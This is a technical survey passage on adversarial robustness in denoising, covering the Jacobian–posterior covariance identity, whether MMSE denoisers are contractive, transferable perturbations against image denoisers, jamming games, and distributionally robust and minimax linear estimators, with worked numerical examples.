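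The gap arises because the clean signals vary in few directions, which is also why the projection removes most random noise. If they varied in only 10 directions, the projection would remove 99.9% of the random noise and the ratio would be 1,000. Even a cleverer denoiser could not detect a small perturbation e within the subspace, because x + e is also a plausible clean signal. Real photographs do not lie in a flat subspace, but they vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count would allow, and the argument depends on little else.

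### How far a small perturbation moves the estimate

The response of a nonlinear denoiser depends on where the observation lies. Its Jacobian J(y), the matrix of partial derivatives of the estimate with respect to the observation, describes that response: a small perturbation e moves the estimate by about J(y)e. Differentiating Tweedie's formula, m(y) = y + σ²∇log p(y), gives J(y) = I + σ²∇²log p(y). The posterior covariance is σ² times this matrix, as the formula from Lai and colleagues shows, so

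$$J(y)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid y]}{\sigma^2}.$$

Wolf and colleagues prove a more general version for noise correlated between pixels, in which the inverse of the noise covariance replaces 1/σ².

The identity implies that an attacker moves the estimate furthest by perturbing the input along the direction in which the clean signal remains most uncertain after the observation. It also shows why a low standard risk gives little protection. This risk equals σ² times the average sum of the Jacobian's eigenvalues, but an attacker needs only one large eigenvalue. In the subspace example, 100 eigenvalues equal 0.99 and the other 9,900 are zero.

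For the signal of +1 or −1 with σ = 0.5, the posterior variance at y is 1 − tanh²(4y). At y = 0 it equals 1, so the denoiser's slope there is 1/0.25 = 4. Moving the observation from 0.1 to −0.1 moves the estimate from 0.38 to −0.38, nearly four times as far. At y = 1, where a noiseless signal of +1 would lie, the slope is only 0.005.

Random noise puts the observation between −0.1 and 0.1 about 2% of the time. An attacker can aim for that range, either by waiting for inputs that already lie near it or by pushing others towards it. With a budget of 0.2 on every input, the attack raises the risk from 0.069 to 0.164, while the same perturbation with a random sign raises it to 0.095.

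Weaker noise makes the steep region steeper and harder to reach by chance. At σ = 0.3 the slope at zero is 11, and random noise puts the observation between −0.1 and 0.1 only about 0.1% of the time. Wolf and colleagues show that, as the noise vanishes, the MMSE denoiser approaches a rule that picks the nearest possible clean signal, and that this rule can jump where two signals are equally near. In the example, it jumps from −1 to +1 at y = 0.

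Denoising repeatedly can also amplify a perturbation. Applying tanh(4y) three times to 0.1 gives 0.38, then 0.91, then 0.999, while −0.1 ends near −1, so an initial difference of 0.2 grows to almost 2. *The Prior-Force Family of Implicit Denoiser Priors and Its Decisions* (Liang, Wen and Lu, 2026) gives the general test for a point that the denoiser returns unchanged. Repeated denoising pulls nearby observations towards the point if the largest eigenvalue of the posterior covariance there is below σ², and moves some of them away if it is above σ².

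The identity is only a guide for a trained network, because training brings the network's outputs close to the posterior mean on average without forcing its slopes to match. Liang and colleagues note that a trained denoiser's Jacobian, unlike a covariance matrix, may be asymmetric and may even have negative eigenvalues. Wolf and colleagues point out that finding the worst slope over all inputs exactly is NP-hard for a network built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, so an exact answer is impractical for large networks.

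### Whether MMSE denoisers are contractive

A denoiser is contractive if two estimates are never further apart than the observations that produced them. (Mathematicians call this "nonexpansive" and reserve "contractive" for a strict decrease, but denoising papers often use one word for both.) An MMSE denoiser is contractive in this sense if no eigenvalue of its Jacobian exceeds 1. A perturbation of size ε would then move the estimate by at most ε.

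An MMSE denoiser is not always contractive, as the slope of 4 in the example above shows. Some papers nevertheless state that every MMSE denoiser is contractive. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this claim to bound how much a diffusion model can stretch the difference between two inputs. In their proof, Yeh, Yu and colleagues derive the Jacobian identity correctly but then assert that the density of the noisy observations is log-concave, without placing any condition on the clean signals.

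A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards, so the density halfway between two points is at least the geometric mean of the densities at those points. Gaussian and Laplace densities are log-concave. A density with two separate peaks is not, because it is lower halfway between the peaks than at either peak. The distribution of photographs very likely isn't log-concave either, because the average of two unrelated photographs is a double exposure, which is much rarer in a photo collection than ordinary pictures.

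If the prior is log-concave, the density p after adding Gaussian noise is also log-concave. The matrix ∇²log p(y) then has no positive eigenvalues, so J(y) = I + σ²∇²log p(y) has none above 1. *GEPC* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs with diffusion models, reaches a similar bound through the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, which limit the covariance of log-concave distributions. Conversely, if the denoiser is contractive at every noise level, then every noisy density is log-concave, and so is the prior, which is their limit as the noise vanishes.

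A prior that is not log-concave can still give a contractive denoiser at a given noise level. When the signal is +1 or −1, the denoiser's largest slope is 1/σ², so it is contractive when the noise variance σ² is at least 1. Liang and colleagues use the borderline case, where the slope at zero is exactly 1.

Yeh and colleagues attribute the property to the theory of vector approximate message passing, a method for recovering signals from indirect measurements. But the original paper, *Vector Approximate Message Passing* (2016), proves contraction only for strongly log-concave densities and, in an average sense, for a denoiser matched to the actual noise level. It warns that the property may fail when neither condition holds.

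The other half of the claim, that no eigenvalue is negative, is true for any prior because a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. *Provable Convergence of Plug-and-Play Priors with MMSE denoisers* (2020) relies on this weaker property. The property ensures that a small change to the observation never moves the estimate in the opposite direction, but it does not limit how far the estimate moves. Wolf and colleagues give a limit that holds for every prior. If no clean signal has a norm above M, the eigenvalues cannot exceed M²/σ². For signals of ±1 with σ = 0.5, this limit is 4, and the denoiser reaches it. For a 256 × 256 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and noise of 25/255, the limit is almost seven million, which is too loose to be useful.

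Whether a denoiser amplifies errors matters most when an algorithm calls it repeatedly, as in plug-and-play reconstruction, which alternates between denoising an image and fitting it to measurements. If the denoiser can amplify errors, the fitting step must shrink them enough to compensate. Wolf and colleagues prove an error bound that covers such denoisers, but only if the measurements record all relevant directions almost equally well. For a denoiser with an amplification bound of 4, the best-recorded direction can be only about 3% stronger than the worst.

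Contraction and robustness are also different things. The subspace denoiser is contractive, yet a chosen perturbation does it 100 times the damage of a random one. Forcing a denoiser to be contractive can even make it less robust. For the signal of ±1 with σ = 0.5, consider the rule that returns y, cut off at −1 and +1. Its slope never exceeds 1, and practically no contractive rule has a lower standard risk. Compare it with the MMSE denoiser:

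| Denoiser | Largest slope | Standard risk | Robust risk, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(4y) | 4 | 0.069 | 0.164 |
| y, cut off at ±1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.227 |

The steep denoiser does better than the contractive rule on both measures at this budget. It corrects most observations almost perfectly and leaves large errors only when the observation is near zero, while the contractive rule leaves part of the perturbation in most inputs.

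### Experiments on image reconstruction

Much of the early experimental evidence came from medical imaging. An MRI or CT scanner records measurements Ax + n, where the matrix A describes the scanner, and a computer reconstructs the image x from them. Antun and colleagues (2020) and Genzel and colleagues (2022) tested neural networks for this task against perturbations chosen to spoil the result. Krainovic and colleagues reviewed these and similar studies and report that the networks were consistently much more sensitive to chosen perturbations than to random ones.

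That finding still stands, but it left open whether neural networks were the cause. Darestani and colleagues (2021) also attacked classical methods, including ℓ1-regularised least squares, which looks for an image that fits the measurements and has a simple description, and found it similarly sensitive. An engineer therefore can't make a scanner safe just by going back to a classical algorithm.

Part of this sensitivity comes from the scanner. If A records some component of the image at a tenth of its strength, any method that recovers the component fully, whether a neural network or a formula from the 1960s, has to multiply it by ten. The method also multiplies any perturbation of that component by ten, which increases the perturbation's energy a hundredfold.

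Krainovic and colleagues found that, in most of the problems researchers studied, the squared error caused by an ℓ2 perturbation grew roughly in proportion to the perturbation's energy. A smooth denoiser behaves this way when the perturbation e is small, because e moves the estimate by about J(y)e, so doubling e quadruples the squared error. The networks were thus stable up to a constant, which makes them look less fragile, but the constant might be large, and a constant of 100 would still be serious for a hospital.

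### Perturbations that transfer between denoisers

An attacker may not know which denoiser a system uses. In *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attack designed for one denoiser also works on others. They took twelve standard greyscale images and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 brightness levels. They then used projected gradient descent to find perturbations, of at most 3 levels per pixel, that would damage the output of DnCNN, a widely used convolutional network, and gave the same perturbed images to other denoisers.

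They measured quality by PSNR, a logarithmic form of the mean squared error. Higher is better, and a loss of 3 decibels (dB) means that this error has doubled.

| Denoiser | Type | PSNR, random noise only | PSNR, with perturbation made for DnCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN | Convolutional | 30.39 | 29.51 |
| DnCNN-B | Convolutional, not told the noise level | 30.34 | 29.39 |
| SwinIR | Transformer | 30.4 | 29.4 |
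| CTNet | Convolutional and Transformer | 30.83 | 29.71 |
| DeamNet | Network modelled on an iterative algorithm | 30.69 | 29.61 |

The perturbation hurt the other four denoisers at least as much as the one it was made for. DnCNN lost 0.88 dB, or about 22% more squared error, from a perturbation with at most 1.4% of the noise energy. The loss varied between images, with SwinIR losing 2.3 dB on a picture of a house and 0.5 dB on one of a parrot. In flat areas, DnCNN's output contained textures that were not in the original scene.

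Such easy transfer is uncommon among image classifiers, so Ning and colleagues looked for a cause. Similar network structure could not explain it, since SwinIR is built very differently from DnCNN. Shared training images could not explain it either, because perturbations made for a DnCNN trained on animals also worked against one trained on landscapes, and vice versa. The remaining candidate was the Gaussian noise that engineers add to every training image.

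The researchers attribute the failure to how noise behaves in high dimensions. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on d pixels almost always has a norm close to σ√d, so a network trains only on noise from a thin shell. A perturbation that points along the noise pushes it off the shell. In the planes the researchers examined, perturbations close to the direction of the noise did the most harm, and those pointing away from it did none. The picture's content made little difference.

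Changing every pixel by 3 intensity levels at random would raise the overall noise level from 25 to 25.2, but if each change had the same sign as the noise already in that pixel, the level would rise to 27.5. An attacker can therefore break the assumption of a known noise level with a perturbation that would barely change that level if its signs were random. Consistent with this, mixing images at noise level 26 into DnCNN's training raised its score on the perturbed images from 29.51 to 30.02. But those perturbations were made for the original DnCNN, and a fresh attack on the retrained network might do more damage.

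The noise level can't be the whole explanation, because DnCNN-B, a blind denoiser that works without a specified noise level, lost slightly more than DnCNN did. A broader explanation is that all these networks approximate the same function, the posterior mean, so they make similar errors and respond similarly to small changes. The most damaging perturbation points along the existing error, and much of that error is leftover noise (86% of the squared error in the Gaussian example). This would explain both the harmful direction and the transfer, although Ning and colleagues did not test it directly.

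Under either explanation, keeping the choice of denoiser secret gives little protection, because an attacker can prepare perturbations on their own denoiser and expect them to work against the secret one.

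## Estimating when the attacker chooses the noise distribution

A defender who expects an attack can choose the denoiser with the lowest risk after the attacker has responded. In the simplest version, the attacker can choose any distribution for the perturbation as long as its average power stays within a limit.

### Saddle points

Let e stand for the attacker's rule for producing perturbations, which may involve chance, and let R(f, e) be the average squared error of denoiser f under that rule. In this zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, a saddle point is a pair (f\*, e\*) with

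$$R(f^*, e)\;\le\;R(f^*, e^*)\;\le\;R(f, e^*)$$

for every allowed e and f. The left inequality means that no other attack does more harm to f\*. The right one means that f\* is the MMSE denoiser for the attack e\*. A defender with a saddle point can publish f\* in advance, because its risk will not exceed R(f\*, e\*) whatever the attacker does. In a game without one, whoever moves second has an advantage.

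For example, suppose the signal is Gaussian with variance 1, the background noise is Gaussian with variance 0.1, and the attacker's average power 𝔼[e²] is at most 0.2. A defender who expects no attack uses y/1.1 = 0.909y. If the attacker can see neither the signal nor the noise, the saddle point is Gaussian jamming of variance 0.2 against the denoiser y/1.3 = 0.769y. No other independent noise of the same power does more harm to this denoiser, because the risk of a linear denoiser depends only on the variances here. The defender can't improve on 0.769y either, since it is the MMSE denoiser for Gaussian jamming. Its risk is 0.3/1.3 = 0.231, compared with 0.256 for 0.909y under the same jamming.

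### Why the jammer wants the best denoiser to be linear

The denoiser 0.769y has a risk of 0.231 against any independent noise of power 0.2, whatever the shape of the signal's distribution. A jammer therefore cannot raise the risk above 0.231, and reaches it only if no nonlinear denoiser does better. Akyol and colleagues based their general solution on this observation, concluding that the jammer should, if possible, choose noise that makes the MMSE denoiser linear.

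Gaussian noise does this for a Gaussian signal, but not for other signals. If the signal is +1 or −1, the tanh denoiser's risk under Gaussian noise is only 0.102.

Akyol, Viswanatha and Rose (2011), in *On Conditions for Linearity of Optimal Estimation*, worked out which noise makes the MMSE denoiser linear. Their condition uses the characteristic function of a distribution, F(ω) = 𝔼[exp(iωx)], which determines the distribution completely. Characteristic functions multiply when independent variables add. If β is the variance of the total noise divided by that of the signal (0.3 in the example), the matching condition is

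$$F_{n+e}(\omega)=F_x(\omega)^{\beta},\qquad\text{so the jammer needs}\qquad F_e(\omega)=\frac{F_x(\omega)^{\beta}}{F_n(\omega)}.$$

When β is a whole number, the total noise must have the same distribution as the sum of β independent copies of the signal. For example, suppose the signal, the background noise and the jamming are independent and identically distributed, so that β = 2. By symmetry, each has the same average given the observation y, which is their sum, so the posterior mean of the signal is y/3, which is linear. This argument does not require the distribution to be Gaussian. When β = 1/2, the signal must have the same distribution as the sum of two independent copies of the noise.

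For the Gaussian example, the formula gives exp(−0.15ω²)/exp(−0.05ω²) = exp(−0.1ω²), the characteristic function of a Gaussian with variance 0.2, as expected.

Often no matching noise exists. For example, a signal of ±1 has none at β = 0.3, because the sum of three independent copies of the signal would need the same distribution as the sum of ten independent copies of the noise. The first sum can take only four values, while the second can take at least eleven for any random noise. Akyol and colleagues assume in their main theorem that F_x(ω)^β is a valid characteristic function, but the quotient F_e must be valid too. For a Laplace signal with Gaussian background noise, the quotient grows without limit, but a characteristic function never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the jammer cannot make the best denoiser exactly linear.

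In 2013, Akyol and colleagues knew of no general solution for the worst noise in such cases, so they proposed an approximation that expands the MMSE denoiser in polynomials. The linear term depends only on the variances, and the higher terms measure how much a nonlinear denoiser improves on a linear one, so the jammer looks for noise that makes the higher terms small. The problem is easier when the noise is much stronger than the signal, because matching noise then resembles a sum of many copies of the signal, which is close to Gaussian. Over a channel with Gaussian background noise, the jammer can then send Gaussian noise without knowing the signal's distribution.

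### The shared random sign

A jammer who sees the signal can subtract part of it. With a power of 0.2, the attacker can send e = −0.447x, which leaves the observation y = 0.553x + n. The denoiser 0.769y then has a risk of

$$(1-0.769\times0.553)^2+0.769^2\times0.1=0.390,$$

much more than the 0.231 under independent jamming.

Başar and Wu (1985), in *A Complete Characterization of Minimax and Maximin Encoder-Decoder Policies for Communication Channels*, showed how a radio link can remove this advantage. For each message, the sender and receiver share a random sign s, equally likely to be +1 or −1, which the jammer doesn't know. The sender transmits sx and the receiver multiplies its estimate by s. If a is the denoiser's multiplier, the error is

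$$(a-1)\,x+s\,a\,(n+e).$$

After squaring, the product of x and e has a factor of s, so it averages to zero. Seeing the signal no longer helps the jammer, and the risk returns to 0.231. Başar and Wu proved that this gives a saddle point for Gaussian signals, in which the jammer sends Gaussian noise independent of the message. Akyol and colleagues extended the result to other signals that satisfy the matching condition. In practice, two pseudorandom number generators with the same secret seed can supply the sign.

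The sign must be +1 or -1 with equal probability, because an attacker who knows that +1 is more common can subtract the signal and gain on average. Even then, the sign gives no protection against an attacker who sees the background noise, since n and e have the same sign in the error. Such an attacker could raise the risk to 0.398 by amplifying the noise. Başar and Wu rule this out by assuming that the jamming is independent of the background noise.

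A photograph has no sender who could flip the sign of the light before the attacker acts. Flipping the pixel values afterwards doesn't help, because it also flips the perturbation. The defender of an image system therefore can't use a shared sign against the correlated attacker.

Başar and Wu also solved the problem without it. In the example, the best guaranteed risk against an attacker who sees the signal but not the noise is 0.300, achieved by f(y) = y, which returns the observation unchanged. Its error is n + e, which contains no multiple of x for the attacker to add to.

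| Denoiser | Risk, no attack | Risk, independent jamming | Risk, attacker sends −0.447x |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.909y | 0.091 | 0.256 | 0.330 |
| 0.769y | 0.112 | 0.231 | 0.390 |

The denoiser built for independent jamming is the worst of the three against the correlated attacker. Başar and Wu show that a game in which the sender can choose any fixed encoding has no saddle point, because a sender who moves second can always switch to the sign the attacker did not plan for. When the sender has no choice of encoding, as with a photograph, a saddle point exists. There, the attacker sends −0.3x plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.11, and the MMSE denoiser against that mixture returns y unchanged.

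In a later jamming game, from *Robust one-shot estimation over shared networks in the presence of denial-of-service attacks* (Zhang and Vasconcelos, 2023), the jammer can block a measurement but can't alter it. To the receiver, a blocked measurement looks like a collision between data packets. The sensor can also stay silent to save power, and the receiver infers from its silence that the measurement is close to a default value. Zhang and Vasconcelos found that a jammer who can detect transmissions often does best by blocking the channel even when it is idle, because the receiver then can't distinguish silence from a blocked message.

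### Robust Wiener filtering

When the input has many pixels or frequencies, the attacker also chooses how to distribute the noise power among them. Kassam, Poor and their collaborators studied this problem for stationary signals in the late 1970s and the 1980s, and Levy and Nikoukhah describe the approach in *Robust Least-Squares Filtering With a Relative Entropy Constraint*. The engineer specifies a set of possible power spectra and looks for the filter with the smallest worst-case error over that set. One kind of set keeps each spectrum between an upper and a lower curve. Another fixes the total power in each of several frequency bands but lets it be distributed in any way within a band. A third, taken from Peter Huber's work on robust statistics, consists of mixtures of the expected spectrum with a small share of an arbitrary one.

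In the earlier two-frequency example, with signal powers of 4 and 0.04 and a noise power of 0.16 at each frequency, suppose an attacker can add noise with a total power of 0.2. The attacker does the most damage by putting it all at the strong frequency, which raises the smallest achievable error from 0.186 to 0.362. Putting it all at the weak frequency would barely matter, because the filter already suppresses that frequency. The robust filter is the ordinary Wiener filter for the worst-case noise spectrum, so it multiplies the strong frequency by 0.917 instead of 0.962 and keeps the same multiplier for the weak one.

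Levy and Nikoukhah note that this approach can be hard to carry out because a saddle point may have no simple formula even when it exists.

### Uncertainty measured by Wasserstein distance

*Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation* (Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2019) treats the distributions of both signal and noise as uncertain. The engineer starts with a best guess for each, called the nominal distribution, and allows every distribution within a certain distance of it. These distributions form the ambiguity set.

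They measure distance by the type-2 Wasserstein distance,

$$W(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\lVert u-v\rVert_2^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where π ranges over all ways of pairing draws u from P with draws v from Q. If P and Q are piles of sand, W² is the lowest cost of reshaping one into the other, when moving a grain costs the square of the distance it travels. A Wasserstein ball contains all distributions within a given distance of its centre. The ambiguity set uses one ball of radius ρₓ for the signal and another of radius ρₙ for the noise, and keeps signal and noise independent.

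Adding e to the noise moves its distribution by at most the square root of the attacker's power 𝔼[e²], because pairing each n with n + e is one of the possible pairings. A radius of ρₙ = 0.447 therefore covers every attacker with power 0.2 who doesn't see the signal, including one who sees the background noise.

With Gaussian nominal distributions, the worst distributions in the set are also Gaussian, and the best denoiser is affine: it multiplies the observation by a matrix and adds a constant. For a single number with mean zero, the worst case simply adds each radius to the corresponding standard deviation. In the running example the denoiser multiplies y by

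$$\frac{(1+\rho_x)^2}{(1+\rho_x)^2+(0.316+\rho_n)^2}.$$

If both radii are zero, the estimate is the ordinary Bayesian one, 0.909y. Allowing for uncertainty about the noise increases the shrinkage, so ρₙ = 0.447 gives 0.632y, with a risk of 0.368. Uncertainty about the signal reduces the shrinkage, and ρₓ = 1 with a known noise distribution gives 0.976y. As ρₓ grows, the multiplier approaches 1, the minimax answer for a signal that could be anything. An engineer can therefore use the radii to set how much the estimate relies on the prior, from completely to not at all.

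Computing the solution for many pixels looks difficult, because finding the Wasserstein distance between two general distributions is extremely hard. Nguyen and colleagues get an upper bound on the risk by restricting the defender to affine denoisers and enlarging the ambiguity set, and a lower bound by restricting the attacker to Gaussian distributions. Both restricted problems depend only on means and covariances. When the nominal distributions are Gaussian, the two bounds are equal, so either problem gives the exact answer.

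It remains to find the signal and noise covariances, within their balls, that maximize the MMSE. This problem is convex, so any local maximum is also global. The robust denoiser is then the ordinary MMSE denoiser for those covariances. Nguyen and colleagues solve the problem with a Frank–Wolfe algorithm that is orders of magnitude faster than general-purpose solvers. At each step, the algorithm replaces the objective with a linear approximation, finds the best covariances for that approximation and moves part of the way towards them. *Exactly or Approximately Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation* (2025) gives exact or approximate solutions to the same problem, depending on the balls' radii.

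The size of the covariance matrix is still an obstacle for images. For a 256 × 256 greyscale image, the matrix has more than four billion entries, so an engineer would have to work on small patches or assume some structure. The Gaussian nominal distribution is a more serious limitation because it leads to an affine denoiser, which loses whatever a nonlinear denoiser such as the tanh gains from the real shape of the signal's distribution.

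### Uncertainty measured by relative entropy

The answer can depend heavily on the choice of distance. Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) under q, where p is the nominal density and q the actual one. It depends on how much the probabilities change, while Wasserstein distance depends on how far the values move. If a noiseless signal takes the values ±1 and an attacker shifts them to ±1.01, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 but the relative entropy is infinite, because the new values have probability zero under the nominal distribution.

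*Robust least-squares estimation with a relative entropy constraint* (Levy and Nikoukhah, 2004) limits the relative entropy between the actual and nominal joint distributions of signal and observation. For a Gaussian nominal model, the best denoiser is the ordinary one, whatever the limit. For stationary signals, the Wiener filter that uses the whole recording therefore stays optimal.

Zorzi (2015), in *On the Robustness of the Bayes and Wiener Estimators under Model Uncertainty*, restates the theorem in a form that shows why. The worst distribution increases only the variance of the signal, leaving the variance of the observation and the covariance between the two unchanged. All the extra variation is in the part of the signal that the observation doesn't reveal, so no denoiser can recover it. Zorzi proves the same for a wider family of divergences between Gaussian distributions, and notes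 that for other divergences the ordinary estimator may not stay optimal.

In the running example, the attack e = −0.447x has a relative entropy of 1.0 from the nominal model. The worst distribution with relative entropy at most 1.0 raises the risk of the ordinary denoiser, 0.909y, from 0.091 to 0.410, and no other denoiser has a lower worst-case risk. But against the attack e = −0.447x, the ordinary denoiser has a risk of 0.330, while leaving the observation unchanged has a risk of 0.300. The ordinary denoiser is optimal in the theorem because the worst case is so severe that changing the denoiser can't help. A defender who faces a more limited attacker may do better with a different denoiser.

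Nguyen and colleagues make the related criticism that the radius of a relative-entropy ball has no effect on the denoiser, so an engineer can't improve performance by tuning it. The Wasserstein radii do change the amount of shrinkage. Under relative entropy, the worst-case noise is negatively correlated with the signal. Levy and Nikoukhah suggested restricting the set to models with independent noise, and Nguyen and colleagues later imposed this restriction on their own Wasserstein set.

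The theorem also fails for filters that run in real time. If a filter uses the whole recording, its error is uncorrelated with every reading, so the worst-case distribution can enlarge the error without changing anything else. A real-time filter's error is usually correlated with later readings, and the worst-case distribution then also changes the relation between the signal and the readings. Levy and Nikoukhah derived equations for the best real-time filter but found no closed-form solution. *Robust State Space Filtering under Incremental Model Perturbations* (2010) sets a separate entropy limit for each time step. This leads to a risk-sensitive filter, which penalises large errors more heavily than the ordinary Kalman filter does.

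### Which attackers these models describe

The best denoiser depends heavily on what the attacker can see. For an attacker with average power 0.2 in the running example, the saddle points are:

| What the attacker sees | Best denoiser | Guaranteed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither signal nor noise | 0.769y | 0.231 |
| The signal | y | 0.300 |
| The noise | 0.632y | 0.368 |
| Both | 0.774y | 0.461 |

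Stronger shrinkage can increase the risk under some attacks. The denoiser 0.632y is best against an attacker who sees only the noise, but an attacker who sees only the signal can raise its risk to 0.463, compared with 0.330 for the ordinary denoiser 0.909y.

The first row covers interference, a sensor that has become noisier than its specification, and a jammer who either can't read the message or doesn't know the shared sign. The independent Wasserstein model suits an engineer who has estimated the signal and noise distributions from limited data and expects the estimates to be somewhat wrong. Nguyen and colleagues argue that ignoring independence when it holds produces weaker estimators. That is a good reason to assume independence for a measuring instrument, but not for an edited photograph, because someone who looks at the picture before editing it can make the perturbation depend on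 it.

Some models allow more dependence. *Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF* (2026) considers tracking a system that changes over time. It puts a Wasserstein ball around the joint distribution of the system's random disturbances and the measurement errors, so the two can be correlated even though the nominal model treats them as uncorrelated.

The last row of the table applies to an attacker who edits digital images, because the attacker usually has the finished file, including its sensor noise, and a good idea of the scene.

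All four guarantees are averages, so the error on a single input can be much larger. An attacker with average power 0.2 can leave 1,999 inputs out of 2,000 unchanged and add +20 or −20 at random to the remaining one. The risk of the estimator 0.769y is still 0.231, but the squared error on the attacked input is about 237. An attacker who wants one particular image misclassified can therefore use all the allowed power on it. Limiting the noise distribution by Wasserstein distance or relative entropy does not prevent this attack, which stays within a Wasserstein radius of 0.447 and has a relative entropy just under 1.

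A bound on the average squared error limits how often large errors occur. If the risk is at most 0.231, no more than 2.31% of inputs can have a squared error above 10. But the bound doesn't limit which inputs these are, and the attacker may be able to choose them.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives more weight to large errors by averaging the squared error over only the worst share α of cases. It chooses the affine estimator that minimizes the highest value of this average over all distributions in a Wasserstein ball. With α = 5%, a large error on one input in 2,000 counts twenty times as much as it does in the ordinary mean. But it is still averaged with 99 others, so it can remain very large.

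A fixed budget for each input rules this out. An attacker who must keep |e| below 0.447 on every input also has an average power below 0.2, so 0.774y has a robust risk of at most 0.461 at that budget. The actual risk is about 0.415, because this attacker can't move power from inputs where it would do little harm to inputs where it would do more.

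## Estimating and training when the attacker perturbs each input

When the attacker has the same budget ε for every input, the best denoiser for one class of signals has an exact formula. This denoiser shrinks the observation more than the MMSE denoiser does, and an engineer can train it by adding extra Gaussian noise to the training data. Nobody has such a formula for neural networks, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

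### The best linear denoiser for a signal in a subspace

Krainovic and colleagues derived the formula for the model behind the energy argument. In this model, the clean signals lie in a k-dimensional subspace and are Gaussian with equal variance in all k directions. S is the average energy of the signal, and N is the average energy of the random noise that falls inside the subspace.

The MMSE denoiser projects the observation onto the subspace and multiplies the result by S/(S + N). Krainovic and colleagues looked for the smallest robust risk among denoisers of the form f(y) = Hy, where H is a symmetric matrix and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget ε. As k grows, the best choice is again to project and then multiply by a constant, which for ε² < S is

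$$\alpha=\frac{1}{S+N}\left(S-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{SN}}{\sqrt{S+N-\varepsilon^2}}\right).$$

With ε = 0 this is the MMSE multiplier. A larger budget makes it smaller, and it reaches zero when ε² = S.

When S = 1, N = 0.16 and ε = 0.5, the second term in the brackets is 0.5 × 0.4/√0.91 = 0.210, so α = 0.790/1.16 = 0.681, compared with 0.862 for the MMSE denoiser. The extra shrinkage raises the standard risk from 0.138 to 0.176 and lowers the robust risk from 0.644 to 0.578.

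### Why extra shrinkage helps

With multiplier α, the estimate has an error even before the attack. Inside the subspace this error is r = αn − (1 − α)x, and its average energy is (1 − α)²S + α²N. A perturbation e in the subspace moves the estimate by αe. The attacker does most harm by pointing e along r, so that the two lengths add. When k is large, the length of r hardly varies from one input to the next, and the robust risk is

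$$R_\varepsilon=\Big(\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2S+\alpha^2N}+\alpha\varepsilon\Big)^2.$$

The MMSE multiplier minimises the square root, so reducing α slightly from there barely changes that term but lowers the second term, αε, in proportion. Some extra shrinkage therefore helps against any attacker with a positive budget.

The harder part of the proof is showing that no other symmetric matrix does better. Krainovic and colleagues first discard the parts of H that act on the component of the observation outside the subspace. Noise there is equally likely to have either sign, so using it can only add error on average.

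They then need the worst perturbation for a general H, which has no closed form. They replace the search over e with a search over a single number λ, using the identity

$$\max_{\lVert e\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\lVert v+He\rVert_2^2=\min_{\lambda}\;\lambda\varepsilon^2+v^\top\Big(I-\tfrac1\lambda HH^\top\Big)^{-1}v,$$

where v is the existing error and λ must be at least the largest eigenvalue of HHᵀ. The right-hand side is convex in the shrinkage factors of H. All directions in the subspace have the same statistics, so by convexity it is best to shrink all of them equally. That leaves a single multiplier to choose. The limit of large k makes the formula exact, and the same denoiser is close to optimal for finite k.

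The theorem covers only symmetric linear denoisers, but for this Gaussian signal no nonlinear denoiser does better in the limit. Against the multiplier 0.681, the attacker's best perturbation is 1.192r, or −0.380x + 0.812n. It cancels part of the signal and amplifies the noise, leaving 0.620x + 1.812n in the subspace. This observation is Gaussian with energy 0.910, so its MMSE multiplier is 0.620/0.910 = 0.681. The defender's multiplier is therefore optimal among all denoisers against the attack that harms it most, which makes the pair a saddle point.

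The same formula, with N = 0.1 and ε² = 0.2, gives the multiplier 0.774 that was best against an attacker who sees both signal and noise and is limited only in average power. Limiting the attacker's power on each input leads to the same risk here as limiting its average, because in many dimensions the existing error has nearly the same length on every input, so the attacker gains nothing by moving power between inputs.

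### The trade-off between standard and robust risk

The standard risk of the robust denoiser is SN/(S + N − ε²), which rises with every increase in the budget it has to withstand. For the example, the figures are:

| Budget ε | Best multiplier | Its standard risk | Its robust risk | Robust risk of the MMSE denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.862 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 0.780 | 0.146 | 0.333 | 0.344 |
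| 0.5 | 0.681 | 0.176 | 0.578 | 0.644 |
| 0.75 | 0.527 | 0.268 | 0.834 | 1.036 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.521 |

Most of the harm from the attack is unavoidable. At a budget of 0.5, the attack raises the MMSE denoiser's risk by 0.506, and the robust denoiser's risk under attack is only 0.066 lower. On inputs that nobody attacks, the robust denoiser's risk is 0.038 higher than the MMSE denoiser's. The robust denoiser therefore gives a lower average squared error only when attackers reach more than about 36% of the inputs. An engineer who considers errors on attacked inputs more serious would switch to it at a lower percentage.

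At a budget of 0.75, the MMSE denoiser does worse than returning zero for every observation, which has a risk of 1. At a budget of 1, no denoiser, linear or nonlinear, can do better than returning zero. The budget then equals the signal's norm, so the attacker can choose e = −x, which cancels the signal and leaves only noise in the observation.

Krainovic and colleagues found the same threshold in neural networks. They trained U-nets, a standard type of image-to-image network, on perturbations chosen to maximise the error. When the energy of the perturbations reached that of the images, the networks learned to return zero.

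The benefit of a robust design depends on the signal as well as the budget. Consider again a single signal x of +1 or −1 with noise variance 0.25 and a budget of 0.2. Against any increasing denoiser that stays between −1 and +1, the worst attack pushes the observation towards the wrong value, so the observation becomes y = 0.8x + n. The MMSE denoiser for this observation is tanh(0.8y/0.25) = tanh(3.2y), which is also the best robust denoiser. Its robust risk is 0.163, compared with 0.164 for the ordinary denoiser tanh(4y), so a robust design helps very little for this signal.

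### Optimal recovery

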